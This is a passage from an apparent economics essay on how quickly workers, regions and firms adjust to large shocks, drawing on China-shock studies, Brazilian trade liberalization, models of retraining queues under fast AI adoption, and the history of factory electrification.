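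f = λ/(λ + g) = D/(D + H)

With a half-life of ten years, the results are as follows.

| Target doubles every | Fraction of the target reached | Years behind the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50% | 10 |
| 4 years | 29% | 7.2 |
| 1 year | 9% | 3.5 |

The last column shows how many years ago the target was at the level society has reached now. This lag shrinks as change speeds up, even though society is further from being adapted. A country could be only three and a half years behind and have done just 9 percent of what was needed. Measuring delays in years can therefore make a society in a fast takeoff look better prepared than it is.

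Society also takes time to fall to these fractions. If it starts fully adapted and the target then doubles every year, it is at 52 percent of the target after one year and 18 percent after three. A short burst of progress therefore leaves society less far behind than the table shows, as long as the target then stops moving.

The formula assumes steady exponential growth, which may be an unlikely path for AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that if human labour and computing power stay fixed, AI progress is exponential only when its feedback loops are exactly the right strength. Progress fizzles out if the loops are slightly weaker and accelerates if they are slightly stronger. If it accelerates, D keeps shrinking and society keeps falling further behind instead of settling at a fixed fraction.

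A doubling of some index of AI capability need not double the number of jobs that firms have to reorganize or the number of laws that need rewriting. The number of affected jobs also can't double for long, because if AI affects 1 percent of jobs today, fewer than seven doublings would bring it to all of them. The formula is useful for the years before that ceiling gets close, and for showing that the same half-life can be harmless when change is slow and disastrous when it is fast.

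### When losses grow or new people replace the old

Losses can cause further losses. When a town's main employer closes, shops lose customers, tax revenue falls, and the young people whom a new employer might have hired move away. If each unit of the gap causes new losses at a rate φ, the gap changes at the rate φ − λ. When φ is larger than λ, the gap widens and has no half-life. Something like this happened in Brazil. *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (Dix-Carneiro and Kovak, 2017) found that the effect of tariff cuts on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10. An economist who assumed a constant rate would have predicted that effect to fade.

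An average can also recover while the people who suffered the loss do not. The payroll clerk eventually retires, and a 22-year-old starts out in a growing occupation. If 2 percent of workers retire each year and young people replace them in undisrupted jobs, the average gap halves about every 35 years, even if no displaced worker ever recovers.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024) include this turnover, at 2 percent a year, in a revision of *Optimal Gradualism*. Added to the 2.7 percent of workers who leave disrupted routine jobs each year, it shortens the half-life from 26 years to about 15. More than two-fifths of the measured recovery would then come from replacing people, and more than half in the case of Chinese imports. To tell how incumbents are doing, researchers have to follow the same individuals over time, because figures for an occupation or a region mix incumbents with entrants. Rodrigo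 Adão and co-authors have studied how this replacement of one cohort by the next shapes technological transitions.

### When too many people need help at once

The constant-rate model assumes that each person recovers just as quickly in a crowd as alone. There is evidence against this. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next 20 years, men displaced when unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings. For men displaced when it was above 8 percent, the loss was 2.8 years. (Both figures discount later losses by 5 percent a year.)

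Crowding is only one possible reason. In a recession employers also want fewer workers, which would make good jobs harder to find even without competition from other displaced workers. Hall and Kudlyak's results also count against a strong crowding effect, since unemployment fell at about the same proportional rate in each recovery. But the two findings are compatible if workers displaced at the same time as many others find jobs almost as fast and have to accept worse ones.

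Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, works out what crowding would mean for AI. The model holds the total amount of automation fixed and changes only the speed. AI eventually takes over 35 percent of labour tasks, and firms have already adopted a tenth of that at the start. Adoption follows an S-curve, fastest in the middle, and takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one. Both paths eventually displace 31.5 percent of the workforce, but displacement peaks at 2.6 percent a year on the slower path and 8.75 percent on the faster one.

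Displaced workers join a queue for retraining, which stands for every route to another job. If U workers are in the queue, the number who complete retraining each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Here Z is the system's capacity, the most people it can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which a worker would finish if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati sets ρ at 1.26 a year, so a worker who faces no queue takes about nine and a half months on average. In the main scenario, capacity is 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, just enough for the peak of the slower path. The expected wait rises to about 17 months when the queue equals one year's capacity, and to about four years when it equals four years' capacity.

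A worker can stay in the queue or leave the labour force, usually for disability insurance or early retirement. Faster adoption makes staying less attractive because the longer queue delays the new job, and because the workers who get through arrive in other industries closer together, which temporarily lowers wages there. On the slower path, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26 percent on the faster path. As shares of the whole workforce, these are about 2.5 percent and 8 percent.

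The cost of the faster path did not fall when Levy Yeyati assumed that other industries could absorb newcomers with much less effect on pay, so the queue seems to matter more than the wages.

Faster adoption also benefits the economy by bringing the productivity gain sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates how big that gain must be for the faster path to break even. For market output, AI must eventually make labour at least 12.0 percent more productive than at the start, which is a one-time rise in the level rather than an annual growth rate. Exits from the labour force account for about 8 points of that threshold, and time spent in the queue accounts for the rest. For welfare, 7.2 percent is enough, because the welfare measure gives some value to the time of people who no longer work.

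Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three illustrative gains from AI, of 1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 percent. Only the largest meets the welfare threshold, and none meets the output threshold. But the studies behind those figures did not assume that AI would take over 35 percent of labour tasks. An AI that could do so might bring a larger gain than any of them, and the faster path could then be better on both measures.

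### What Levy Yeyati assumed and what the data supplied

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks eventually automated | 35% | Assumed |
| Retraining capacity | 2.6% of the workforce a year | Assumed |
| How a queue slows retraining | The formula for M | Assumed |
| Completion rate without a queue | 1.26 a year | Estimated from records of a US training programme |
| Workers who leave for good on the slower path | 8.0% | Estimated from a 2024 survey of displaced workers |
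| How readily workers leave when staying is worth less | Varies with the value of staying | Estimated from extensions of unemployment benefits, with an assumption about how many exits last |
| Value of time outside work | 58% of the earnings given up | Estimated from an experiment with job applicants |

Levy Yeyati thus used the 8 percent as an input to the model, which produced the 26 percent. The survey covered a single point in time, so it could not show whether people who had left the labour force would stay out, or how crowded the labour market had been when they left.

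Capacity is the more serious gap, because the whole argument depends on it and nobody has measured it. The training programme in the table trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, but most people find new work in other ways. Doubling the assumed capacity lowers the welfare threshold from 7.2 to 3.4 percent, and halving it raises the threshold to 9.0 percent. If capacity is lower still, the threshold falls again, because so many workers give up even on the slower path that a faster one does less additional harm. A low threshold can therefore mean that a country is either well prepared or very badly prepared.

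The assumed amount of automation matters as much. The welfare threshold is 3.8 percent if AI automates 25 percent of tasks and 9.9 percent if it automates 45 percent. Letting capacity grow by 5 percent a year lowers the threshold only to 6.5 percent. The model also leaves out any direct productivity gain from AI in the jobs that displaced workers move into, which might persuade more of them to stay in the queue. The 7.2 and 12.0 percent figures are therefore best read as illustrations of how much harm speed could do.

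The model's more durable point is that displacing a worker also imposes a cost on the other people in the queue. At the peak of the slower path, one more displaced worker costs them a total of 1.29 years of average earnings, slightly more than the 1.22 years that the worker's own transition costs. For a worker displaced five years later, the cost to the others is only 0.46 years. A company deciding when to automate has no reason to count that cost, so it may automate at the peak even when society would gain from a delay.

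### When slowing a change raises welfare

Lehr and Restrepo judge slowness less favourably, partly because they ask a different question. In their model, competition pushes the wage in a disrupted job down to the cost of the machine that can do it. Workers in that job earn less until they can leave, while everyone else gains from cheaper goods. A government can reduce the workers' losses by taxing the machine. A 10 percent tax lets the remaining workers charge 10 percent more, and the government can hand out the revenue. The best tax is temporary, because it helps fewer people as workers leave the job.

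They distinguish this from slower technical progress. A small tax mainly discourages uses where the machine was barely cheaper than a worker, so it reduces output only slightly. Slower progress makes the machine more expensive in every use and raises no revenue. If the government already sets the best possible tax, faster progress always raises welfare, because the government could imitate slower progress by raising the tax and would also collect revenue.

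Without such a tax, slower progress can raise welfare if displaced workers have to cut their spending sharply and are slow to move to new jobs, and if the technology improves quickly at the start. But when Lehr and Restrepo applied the model to the automation of routine jobs and to Chinese imports, they found no gain from slower progress, even without taxes and with half-lives of decades.

That result may not carry over to a fast takeoff. Both changes took more than 15 years, so workers had some time to move before competition peaked. In the model, each worker also has the same chance of leaving however many others are trying to leave, so there is no queue of the kind that makes fast change harmful in Levy Yeyati's account. If such queues do form, the case for slowing a very fast change is stronger than Lehr and Restrepo's results suggest.

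Their third example, Colombia, shows how much the best pace of reform depends on how fast workers adjust. In 1990 the government began a reform that cut effective tariffs by 37.5 percent in two years. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that about 3 percent of affected workers moved to other industries each year, a half-life of 23 years. At that rate, the government should still have kept tariffs at a quarter of their original level ten years later. The reform's actual speed would have been right only if about 20 percent had moved each year, a half-life of three and a half years.

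A government can set the pace of its own tariff cuts, but it has to catch up with a technology that private firms are already installing. In the 2022 version of the paper, the best tax on routine automation is 10 to 12.5 percent from 1985 to 1995 and then declines. The 2024 revision lowers the rate for that decade to 7.5 to 10 percent. A legislature that took ten years to pass the tax would have missed the period when it did the most good.

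## How workers and regions adjusted to trade shocks

Trade shocks have produced some of the clearest evidence on how fast workers and regions adjust. When a country opens to foreign competition, some of its industries lose customers within a few years. Those industries tend to cluster in particular towns, so economists can compare the hardest-hit towns with similar ones elsewhere and see how long the difference lasts.

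Until recently, most economists expected the losses to spread out and fade. If furniture factories closed in North Hickory, North Carolina, their workers would look for jobs in other industries and other cities, and similar workers everywhere would earn slightly less. *Long Run Effects of Trade Liberalization on Local Labor Markets* (2021) traces one version of this view to David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson. They argued in 2013 that the losses in jobs and wages would fade as the affected workers changed industries, retired or died, while the gains from trade would last.

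*On the Persistence of the China Shock*, by Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), extended their earlier data from 2007 to 2019. The shock followed China's market reforms. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3 percent in 1991 to almost 18 percent in 2015, and its exports to the United States grew faster after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

### Comparing more and less exposed places

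Autor and colleagues divided the continental United States into 722 commuting zones, each a group of counties that forms one local labour market. They worked out how exposed each zone was from the industries in which its people worked before the shock:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs) × (growth in Chinese imports as a percentage of the industry's US market)

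If furniture makers employ a tenth of a zone's workers, and Chinese imports grow by 20 percent of the US furniture market, furniture adds two points to the zone's exposure. The economists then compared changes in employment and income in more and less exposed zones. They adjusted for how much manufacturing each zone had, so in effect they compared a furniture town with a town whose factories made things that China exported less of.

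American imports can also rise because of events in the United States, such as a housing boom that makes people buy more furniture. To isolate the part of the rise caused by China, the economists used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, which American events hardly affect.

The results measure effects on exposed zones relative to unexposed ones. If trade with China eliminates three jobs per hundred adults in an exposed zone and one in an unexposed zone, the comparison gives a loss of two. It gives the same result if trade eliminates one job in the exposed zone and creates one in the unexposed zone, although the country as a whole may then have no net job loss. The comparison leaves out any effect that is the same everywhere, such as cheaper goods. Losses that spread from exposed zones to their neighbours could also distort it, but Autor and colleagues found only weak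 evidence of such losses.

### Nine years after the shock levelled off

The China trade shock stopped growing in about 2010. China supplied 23.4 percent of US manufacturing imports that year and 23.6 percent in 2018, so the years from 2010 to 2019 show how well places adjusted to a new and fairly stable situation. If the shock had still been growing, that alone could have made losses last.

Exposed places had barely begun to recover. The effect on manufacturing employment was about 30 percent larger in 2015 than in 2007, and by 2019 it had shrunk by only 6 percent from that peak. For a zone with average exposure, Autor and colleagues estimated that Chinese competition lowered manufacturing employment by 1.54 percentage points of the working-age population. This is 55 percent of the decline that actually took place. (The calculation assumes that a zone with no exposure would have lost nothing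 to China.)

About 86 percent of that loss appeared as a lower overall employment rate, so other industries made up for very little of it. That figure is roughly midway between the 74 and 97 percent found in two data sources. Between 2000 and 2019, income per person also grew by about 1.8 percentage points less in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Government payments offset only a little of the difference.

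Few people moved away from exposed zones, and only immigrants and US-born adults aged 25 to 39 clearly declined in number there. House prices also fell, which may have kept people in place by making it cheaper for tenants to stay and harder for owners to sell. Lower house prices may also have held back new businesses, since people often borrow against their homes to start one.

These averages combine zones that fared very differently. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, in North Carolina, were both among the most exposed 5 percent of zones. But in 2000, 43 percent of working-age adults in North Hickory had a manufacturing job and 16 percent had a degree, compared with 17 percent and 34 percent in Raleigh-Cary. Autor and colleagues found that the lasting fall in employment was concentrated in zones with relatively few graduates. Those zones also lost jobs outside manufacturing, and their working-age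 population did not shrink.

In zones with more graduates, the gap in income per person was widest in 2012 and had almost disappeared by 2016. The employment rate eventually rose there, but more because people left than because employers created jobs. For each percentage point of exposure, the working-age population of these zones was about 9 percent smaller by 2019 than it would otherwise have been. The zones adjusted partly by losing people who needed work, and data on a zone can't show how those people fared after they left.

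### Jobs returned, mostly for other people

In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019 by linking the earnings records of nearly all private-sector employees in 43 states. They could therefore see whether a person who lost a factory job later found work in a hospital, for example, and whether that hospital was in the same commuting zone.

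Exposed places eventually gained more jobs than they lost. The study compares zones that differ by one standard deviation in exposure. By 2010 the more exposed zone had lost manufacturing jobs equal to 0.8 percent of its initial working-age population, and other industries had offset about 60 percent of that loss. By 2019 the manufacturing loss had grown to 1.4 percent, but other industries had added 3.5 percent, for a net gain of 2.1 percent.

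These figures are consistent with the 2021 finding that employment had not recovered, because the two use different denominators. The earlier study measured the employment rate, which is the number of jobs divided by the current population, whereas these figures are jobs divided by the population in 2000. For example, two towns might each start with 1,000 working-age adults and 700 jobs. In the first town, nothing changes. The second is more exposed, and by 2019 it has lost 14 factory jobs and gained 35 others, which leaves it with 721 jobs, 21 more than the first town. But its working-age population has grown to about 1,045, so it also has about 24 more adults without a job, and its employment rate has fallen from 70 to 69 percent.

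The numbers for the second town are close to those in *Places versus people*. That paper estimates that the employment rate was 1.4 percentage points lower in 2010 and about 1 point lower in 2019, though the 2019 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a full recovery.

The studies agree about employment rates but not about population. In the 2021 study, the estimated effect of exposure on the working-age population was slightly negative but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 study, that population grew by 3 to 5 percent more in the more exposed zone. The studies measured exposure over different years and controlled for different characteristics of the zones, which may explain the difference. For now, the fall in the employment rate is better supported than the increase in the number of jobs.

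Most of the new jobs went to people who had not been working in the United States when the shock began. Autor and colleagues identify two main groups, people who were under 18 in 2000 and immigrants taking their first US job. Women accounted for about three-quarters of the net gain. The new workers were more likely than previous workers to be Hispanic or to have a degree. They worked in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants, and 62 percent of the net gain was in jobs in the bottom third of the national earnings distribution.

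The source of the money for these jobs is less clear. Autor and colleagues offer one idea for further research. They suggest that as former factory workers retired, their public pensions and health insurance brought federal money into the area and paid for more health care. In this account, younger people then arrived to provide that care, and their children needed schools. This explanation fits the kinds of jobs that grew.

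People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 did less well. By 2010 their employment rate was almost 1 percentage point lower in the more exposed zone. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but many had moved into worse-paid industries. Workers who had started in the top third of earners nearly caught up with their counterparts elsewhere. Those who had started lower down became less likely to rise into the top third, and some who kept factory jobs missed raises they might otherwise have had. Autor and colleagues conclude that, as a group, these manufacturing workers did not fully recover their lost earnings.

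Incumbents also became less likely to take a job in another commuting zone, the opposite of what most trade models predict. Some may have lacked the money to move or been unwilling to leave friends and family. For others, the places they would have moved to may have been struggling too.

Even the decline of manufacturing happened mainly through people who never joined it. More than half of the long-run fall in factory employment came from young people starting work elsewhere or not at all. Former factory workers who moved to other local industries accounted for only 14 percent. A count of layoffs would therefore miss most of the change. (American telephone operators showed a similar split between incumbents and entrants when companies automated their work.)

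### Losses that grew for twenty years in Brazil

The American losses lasted but stopped growing, while Brazil's kept growing long after the shock had ended. In March 1990 a new Brazilian government unexpectedly began to remove trade barriers that had been very high for almost a century. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017) report in *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade* that average tariffs fell from 30.5 percent in 1990 to 12.8 percent in 1995 and then stayed roughly level. Clothing and rubber lost more than 30 percentage points of protection, while agriculture and mining lost little, so regions faced very different shocks depending on what they produced.

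The method was the same as for the China shock. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found that the effect on regional earnings tripled between the tenth year and the twentieth. Further tariff cuts can't explain this, because the cuts were over by 1995. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak also checked whether later events, such as other economic shocks to the same regions, could account for it, and the pattern remained.

In their explanation, capital leaves a region slowly because owners don't scrap working machines. Suppose a tariff cut lowers the price of the shirts that a town produces. The factory keeps running at first, and most of its workers keep their jobs, but the owner stops replacing machines that wear out, and investors build new factories elsewhere. Each year the town's workers have less equipment to work with, so employers pay them less. If workers left as fast as the capital did, pay might hold up for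 those who stayed, but few leave.

The second part of the mechanism is agglomeration, the advantage firms get from being near one another. A shirt factory benefits from having a button supplier and experienced sewers nearby. When a neighbouring factory closes, the supplier may close too, which makes the surviving factory less productive and more likely to close in turn, so the losses grow. Pavcnik (2017) likewise attributes the growing losses to slow-moving capital, local agglomeration and the lack of movement between regions.

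In an early draft of the research, *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics*, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2014) reported that the losses grew steadily for more than a decade and began to level off in the late 2000s. This suggests that capital was approaching its new level, which left the affected regions further behind than they had been in the first years after the reform.

The tripling applies to formal jobs, whose workers have a signed work card giving them access to legal protections and benefits. Informal jobs, which lack these protections and benefits, made up more than half of Brazilian employment in many of these years. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak used the census to include informal workers. From 1991 to 2000, the share of people without any work rose in the regions that faced the biggest tariff cuts. By 2010, growth in informal employment alone had brought that share back to the level of other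 regions. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found no significant long-run effect on informal pay.

Whether Brazil's affected regions recovered therefore depends on the measure used. Within 20 years, the share of people in work had recovered, but formal earnings were further behind than ever.

People who already held formal jobs also fared badly. Compared with similar workers elsewhere, those who started in the hardest-hit regions spent less and less of their time in formal employment. This was about as true of people in shops and other services as of people in industries that competed with imports. The authors think many of them settled for informal work after years without a job. That is plausible, but the census doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show whether the people who lost formal jobs are the same ones who took informal jobs.

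### Where adjustment went differently

Germany also faced a surge of Chinese imports, but China bought German machine tools and cars too. New jobs in exporting regions counteracted the losses in regions that competed with imports. Autor and colleagues note that Japanese regions whose industries imported a lot from China even gained jobs, because their factories used Chinese parts and their exports grew. The same technology or trading partner can therefore have opposite effects on jobs in different countries. Exports did less to help the individual German workers whose industries competed with Chinese imports. Their earnings still grew more slowly than those of comparable workers in other industries.

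Not every import surge caused lasting damage in the United States. When Japanese cars and other durable goods arrived between 1975 and 1985, the regions that faced the most competition had no measurable fall in employment rates. Those regions had relatively high incomes and many graduates and patents, whereas the regions that later competed with China had few graduates or patents. This is consistent with the split between more and less educated zones during the China shock, though one earlier episode can't show that education made the difference.

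Coal regions resemble the places that lost factories to China. US coal mines employed about 264,000 people in 1979, 151,000 in 1990 and 80,000 in 2000. Autor and colleagues found that the effect on local employment rates was largest in 2003, more than two decades after the decline began. The effect then shrank, and by 2019 the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but pay per worker was still lower. The working-age population hardly responded for the first 25 years. The average effect across the country was far smaller than that of the China shock because most areas never had any coal mines.

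Employment recovered much faster after the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. Seven years after the worst point, less than a third of the gap in employment rates between more and less affected zones remained. The gap then widened again, partly because the hardest-hit zones were gaining residents, which lowers the employment rate until the number of jobs catches up. Some of these zones had also had an unsustainable construction boom before the recession, so a full return to their old employment rates was not realistic.

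A likely reason for the difference is that demand returns after a recession, so employers can rehire. Demand for American coal miners and furniture makers did not return, so their regions needed new industries, which take longer to build. In this respect, a technology that permanently takes over a task is more like the decline of coal than a recession.

### Local losses and national gains

All these comparisons leave out trade's effect on the country as a whole. In economic models, trade with China raises Americans' real income by about 0.2 percent on average. Some estimates of how much Chinese imports lowered consumer prices imply a gain several times as large. Autor and colleagues therefore asked how many places were worse off even after counting the national gain. They added various assumed national gains to each zone's estimated income change relative to the national average.

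| Assumed average gain | Zones that still lost | Their share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44% | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25% | 82 | 6.3% |

The last row uses a high estimate of how far prices fell; researchers found an effect about half as large in the United Kingdom. On any of these assumptions, most Americans lived in places that gained on average, and Autor and colleagues don't regard their results as an argument for tariffs. But some places lost outright, and in any zone a price cut of about 1 percent does little for a worker whose pay has fallen by a fifth.

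The models may be less reliable about the pace of adjustment than about the average gain. In one model that lets people move between states and industries, workers have largely finished moving by 2013, 13 years after the shock began, but the measured losses were still there in 2019. Measured incomes also diverged across zones about four times as much as a comparable model predicts.

Critics also object that the jobs would have gone to robots or other low-wage countries anyway, or that the losses were small compared with the millions of jobs the American economy creates and destroys every year. Autor and colleagues reply that the China shock was unusually concentrated in place and time, so people lost their jobs just as their neighbours were losing theirs and the local economy was in recession. This fits Davis and von Wachter's finding that losing a job costs about twice as much when unemployment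 is high.

None of these studies compares a fast shock with a slow one of the same size. They show that losses can last for decades, but not how much smaller the losses would have been if China's exports had grown over 40 years instead of 20. Slow change can also do lasting harm, as the decline of coal did over two decades.

### The rates these studies imply

None of these studies reports a half-life of adjustment, but most measure the same gap in two different years, which is enough to calculate one with the earlier formula. The gaps below are in each study's own units, so only the half-lives are comparable.

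| What recovers | Earlier gap | Later gap | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person in places exposed to China | 3.6 in 2015 | 2.7 in 2019 | 9 years |
| Employment rate in places exposed to China | 1.4 in 2010 | 1.0 in 2019 | 17 years |
| Employment rate of incumbents exposed to China | about 1 in 2010 | 0.3 in 2019 | 5 to 6 years |
| Formal earnings in Brazilian regions | 1 after 10 years | 3 after 20 years | None; the gap grew |
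| Employment rate in coal regions | 0.48 in 2003 | 0.20 in 2019 | 12 to 13 years |
| Employment rate after the Great Recession, to 2016 | 1.6 in 2009 | under 0.53 in 2016 | Under 4.5 years |
| Employment rate after the Great Recession, to 2019 | 1.6 in 2009 | 0.76 in 2019 | 9 years |

These half-lives are rough estimates. Several of the later gaps are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so recovery might have been complete or barely begun. Moving the final year from 2016 to 2019 can also double the estimate, as the two rows for the Great Recession show.

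The evidence suggests that places take roughly one to two decades to make half of their adjustment to a permanent loss of demand, though this varies widely. Places with many graduates closed most of their income gap within four years of its peak, while the Brazilian regions fell further behind by an average of about 12 percent a year during the second decade. In American places exposed to trade with China, the number of jobs took more than a decade to catch up with other places.

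Incumbents returned to work faster than the places recovered, but the half-life of five to six years probably makes their recovery look faster than it was. Autor and colleagues dropped people from the count once they passed 64, so an older worker who never found another job eventually stopped lowering the employment rate. Workers who had started in low-paying manufacturing industries closed only about half of their employment gap in the nine years after 2010. The China studies give no half-life for incumbents' earnings, but they found that earnings had not fully recovered after almost two decades. In Brazil, incumbents' position in the formal labour market was still getting worse.

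None of these studies has a half-life for people entering the workforce, because they had no earlier job from which to measure a loss. In the American data, fewer young people started in high-paying manufacturing industries, but the number starting in other high-paying industries rose by about as much. The new jobs went disproportionately to graduates, women and the children of Hispanic families, while the factory jobs would mostly have gone to young white men without degrees. The earnings records don't show a loss for someone who would have joined the furniture factory at 18 but instead never found steady work.

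## How firms and workers adjusted to electric motors and automatic telephone switching

Trade shocks show how slowly people and places recover from a loss, but they reveal little about how fast firms adopt new technology, because a factory can lose customers to imports without reorganizing. Two older technologies show how long adoption can take. Electric motors, a common precedent in arguments that AI will spread gradually, were driving most factory machinery about 45 years after they were first used in an American factory. Automatic telephone switching took almost 90 years to replace the operators who connected calls by hand. Census takers recorded those operators by name, so economists can also trace what happened to them.

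### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken line shaft could stop a whole room.

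In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) describes how manufacturers got rid of this system in three steps. The first, probably in 1883, was to replace the engine with an electric motor and keep the shafts and belts. In the mid-1890s, a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms this way from one motor. The motor let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but the work inside hardly changed.

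During the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Managers could now stop one workshop while the others ran, and architects could put workshops in wings that a line shaft could not easily have reached. Coal consumption typically fell by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up at most about 3 percent of production costs, so this saved less than 1 percent of the total.

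The large gains came with the third step, unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. With no shafts overhead, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work and install cranes to carry materials between them. They could also put up lighter buildings, because the roof no longer had to support the shafting. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers who had installed electric drive. Their output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Firms had chosen to present these results at engineering meetings, so the reports probably favour the successes.

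The table shows how much of the power capacity for driving American factory machinery was electric. The last column applies the earlier half-life formula to the part that was not yet electric.

| Year | Electric share | Half-life implied by the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | |
| 1909 | 25% | 29 years |
| 1919 | 53% | 15 years |
| 1929 | 78% | 9 years |

Factories adopted electricity at an increasing rate. A forecaster who assumed the first decade's rate would continue would have expected electricity to drive only just over half of factory machinery by 1929.

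These shares also make adoption look more complete than it was. They don't distinguish a motor turning an old line shaft from a motor built into a new machine, and unit drive became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War. A shoe factory in Maine was still using motor-driven line shafts in the early 1960s. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. If one of two identical workshops kept its steam engine and the other installed unit drive with five times the capacity, electricity would account for five-sixths of the horsepower but drive only half the machines.

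### The productivity surge and the cost of replacing old plant

Electrification hardly raised productivity until unit drive was spreading. American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests causes shared by most of manufacturing.

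Paul David, an economic historian, drew attention to the delay in a 1990 article on the dynamo and the computer. His main explanation is that owners couldn't profit by replacing factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered plant costs $10,000 a year to run, and an electric one costs $7,000 a year to run plus $5,000 a year to pay for the new equipment. An owner who has already paid for a steam plant does better to keep it, because switching would raise the yearly cost to $12,000. A newcomer would also have to pay $4,000 a year for the steam plant itself, which brings its total to $14,000 and makes electricity cheaper.

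If David is right, new factories should have electrified before old ones, and owners who only added motors to old plants should have gained little. Adoption should also have sped up when firms were building many new factories, as they were in the 1920s.

The surge had other causes too. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans immigrated each year, until the war and then new laws stopped them. By the early 1920s, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade before. David and Wright think this pushed employers to hire more carefully and keep workers longer, and that these changes and electrification reinforced each other. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron 2025) cites estimates that electrification accounts for between a quarter and half of manufacturing productivity growth in that decade.

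### Old and new cotton mills in North Carolina

National statistics can't show whether existing equipment slowed firms' switch to electricity, because they combine old and new factories. The original census returns for individual factories from this period no longer exist, so Damron used reports from North Carolina's labour department to follow 714 cotton mills from 1905 to 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent, which implies a half-life of about eight and a half years for the share without it.

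New mills took up electricity sooner than existing ones, as David's explanation predicts. The great majority of mills that opened after 1915 had it from the start. Of the 136 that opened after 1919, only 19 opened without it, and three of those had moved into an old factory. Someone building a mill in 1916 could have learned about electricity from much the same engineers and suppliers as someone already running one, so existing mills were more likely held back by their old buildings and machinery than by ignorance.

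But old buildings and machinery seem to have delayed these mills by years rather than generations. About 86 percent of the mills that opened after 1919 started out with electricity, and by 1926 nearly as large a share of all mills used it.

Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills that used none. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced about 1 percent more, a difference that was not statistically significant. This also fits David's explanation, although better managers may have been more likely to choose full electrification, which would explain some of the gap.

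A more reliable test compares changes at mills that electrified with changes at mills that did not. Output per worker rose about 10 percent more at the mills that electrified. Output relative to workers, spindles and horsepower combined rose about 9 percent more, so extra machinery explains little of the gain. Damron thinks the mills arranged their machines better. Better layouts could save a lot of labor, since one 1934 estimate put moving materials at over a fifth of the average factory's wage bill.

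This result supports David's explanation but also limits it. The gain appeared in mills that had existed before they electrified, so an owner could benefit without building a new factory. David's argument rests mainly on whether the benefit was worth the price, and the reports don't include what mills paid to electrify.

Some owners had other reasons to wait. Mills that used only water power, which is cheap once the wheel is in place, switched later than steam-powered mills. Larger mills switched sooner, perhaps because they could spread the cost over more cloth. Outside the textile industry, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than those over 70 kilometres away. Among factories more than 30 kilometres away, distance made no difference. A manufacturer far from the power lines could get electricity only by generating it.

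There is less evidence on mill workers. Mills that electrified did not employ measurably fewer people. They raised the pay of their best-paid men by about 4.5 percent and best-paid women by about 3 percent, but the lowest wages did not change. The reports don't follow individuals, so the mills may have kept the same workers or replaced them.

### How much of the delay was learning

Nobody has estimated how much of the delay each cause explains, but the dates give a rough idea. In the 1880s most manufacturers thought of electricity as a way to bring power to a factory. By 1904, according to Devine, most observers expected unit drive to take over nearly all large tools. So learning what the technology was good for took about two decades, at least among the engineers who wrote about it. Unit drive then took roughly another 15 years to become the most common form of electric drive, and that part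 of the delay needs other explanations.

One factor was the supply of power. In 1909 manufacturers generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, which small firms often couldn't afford to do. By 1919 electric utilities supplied 57 percent, after larger power stations and longer transmission lines had made their electricity cheaper. Another factor was the design of the machines. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

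Firms were also still learning how to use electric motors during these years. In 1905 Detroit Edison, an electric utility, began lending motors to manufacturers and sending engineers to install them for free, because switching did not automatically make customers more productive. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer wrote that it was hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the conditions in a factory.

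Software avoids some of these obstacles. An insurance company can start using a new program without rebuilding its offices or waiting for a power line. But the company still has to find out what the program is good for, change jobs to fit it and get its other systems to work with it. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, argues that a general-purpose technology depends on other changes, from new plant to new regulations and habits of mind, and that these typically take decades. His main precedent is electrification, which required a lot of new plant, so a technology that requires less may not take as long.

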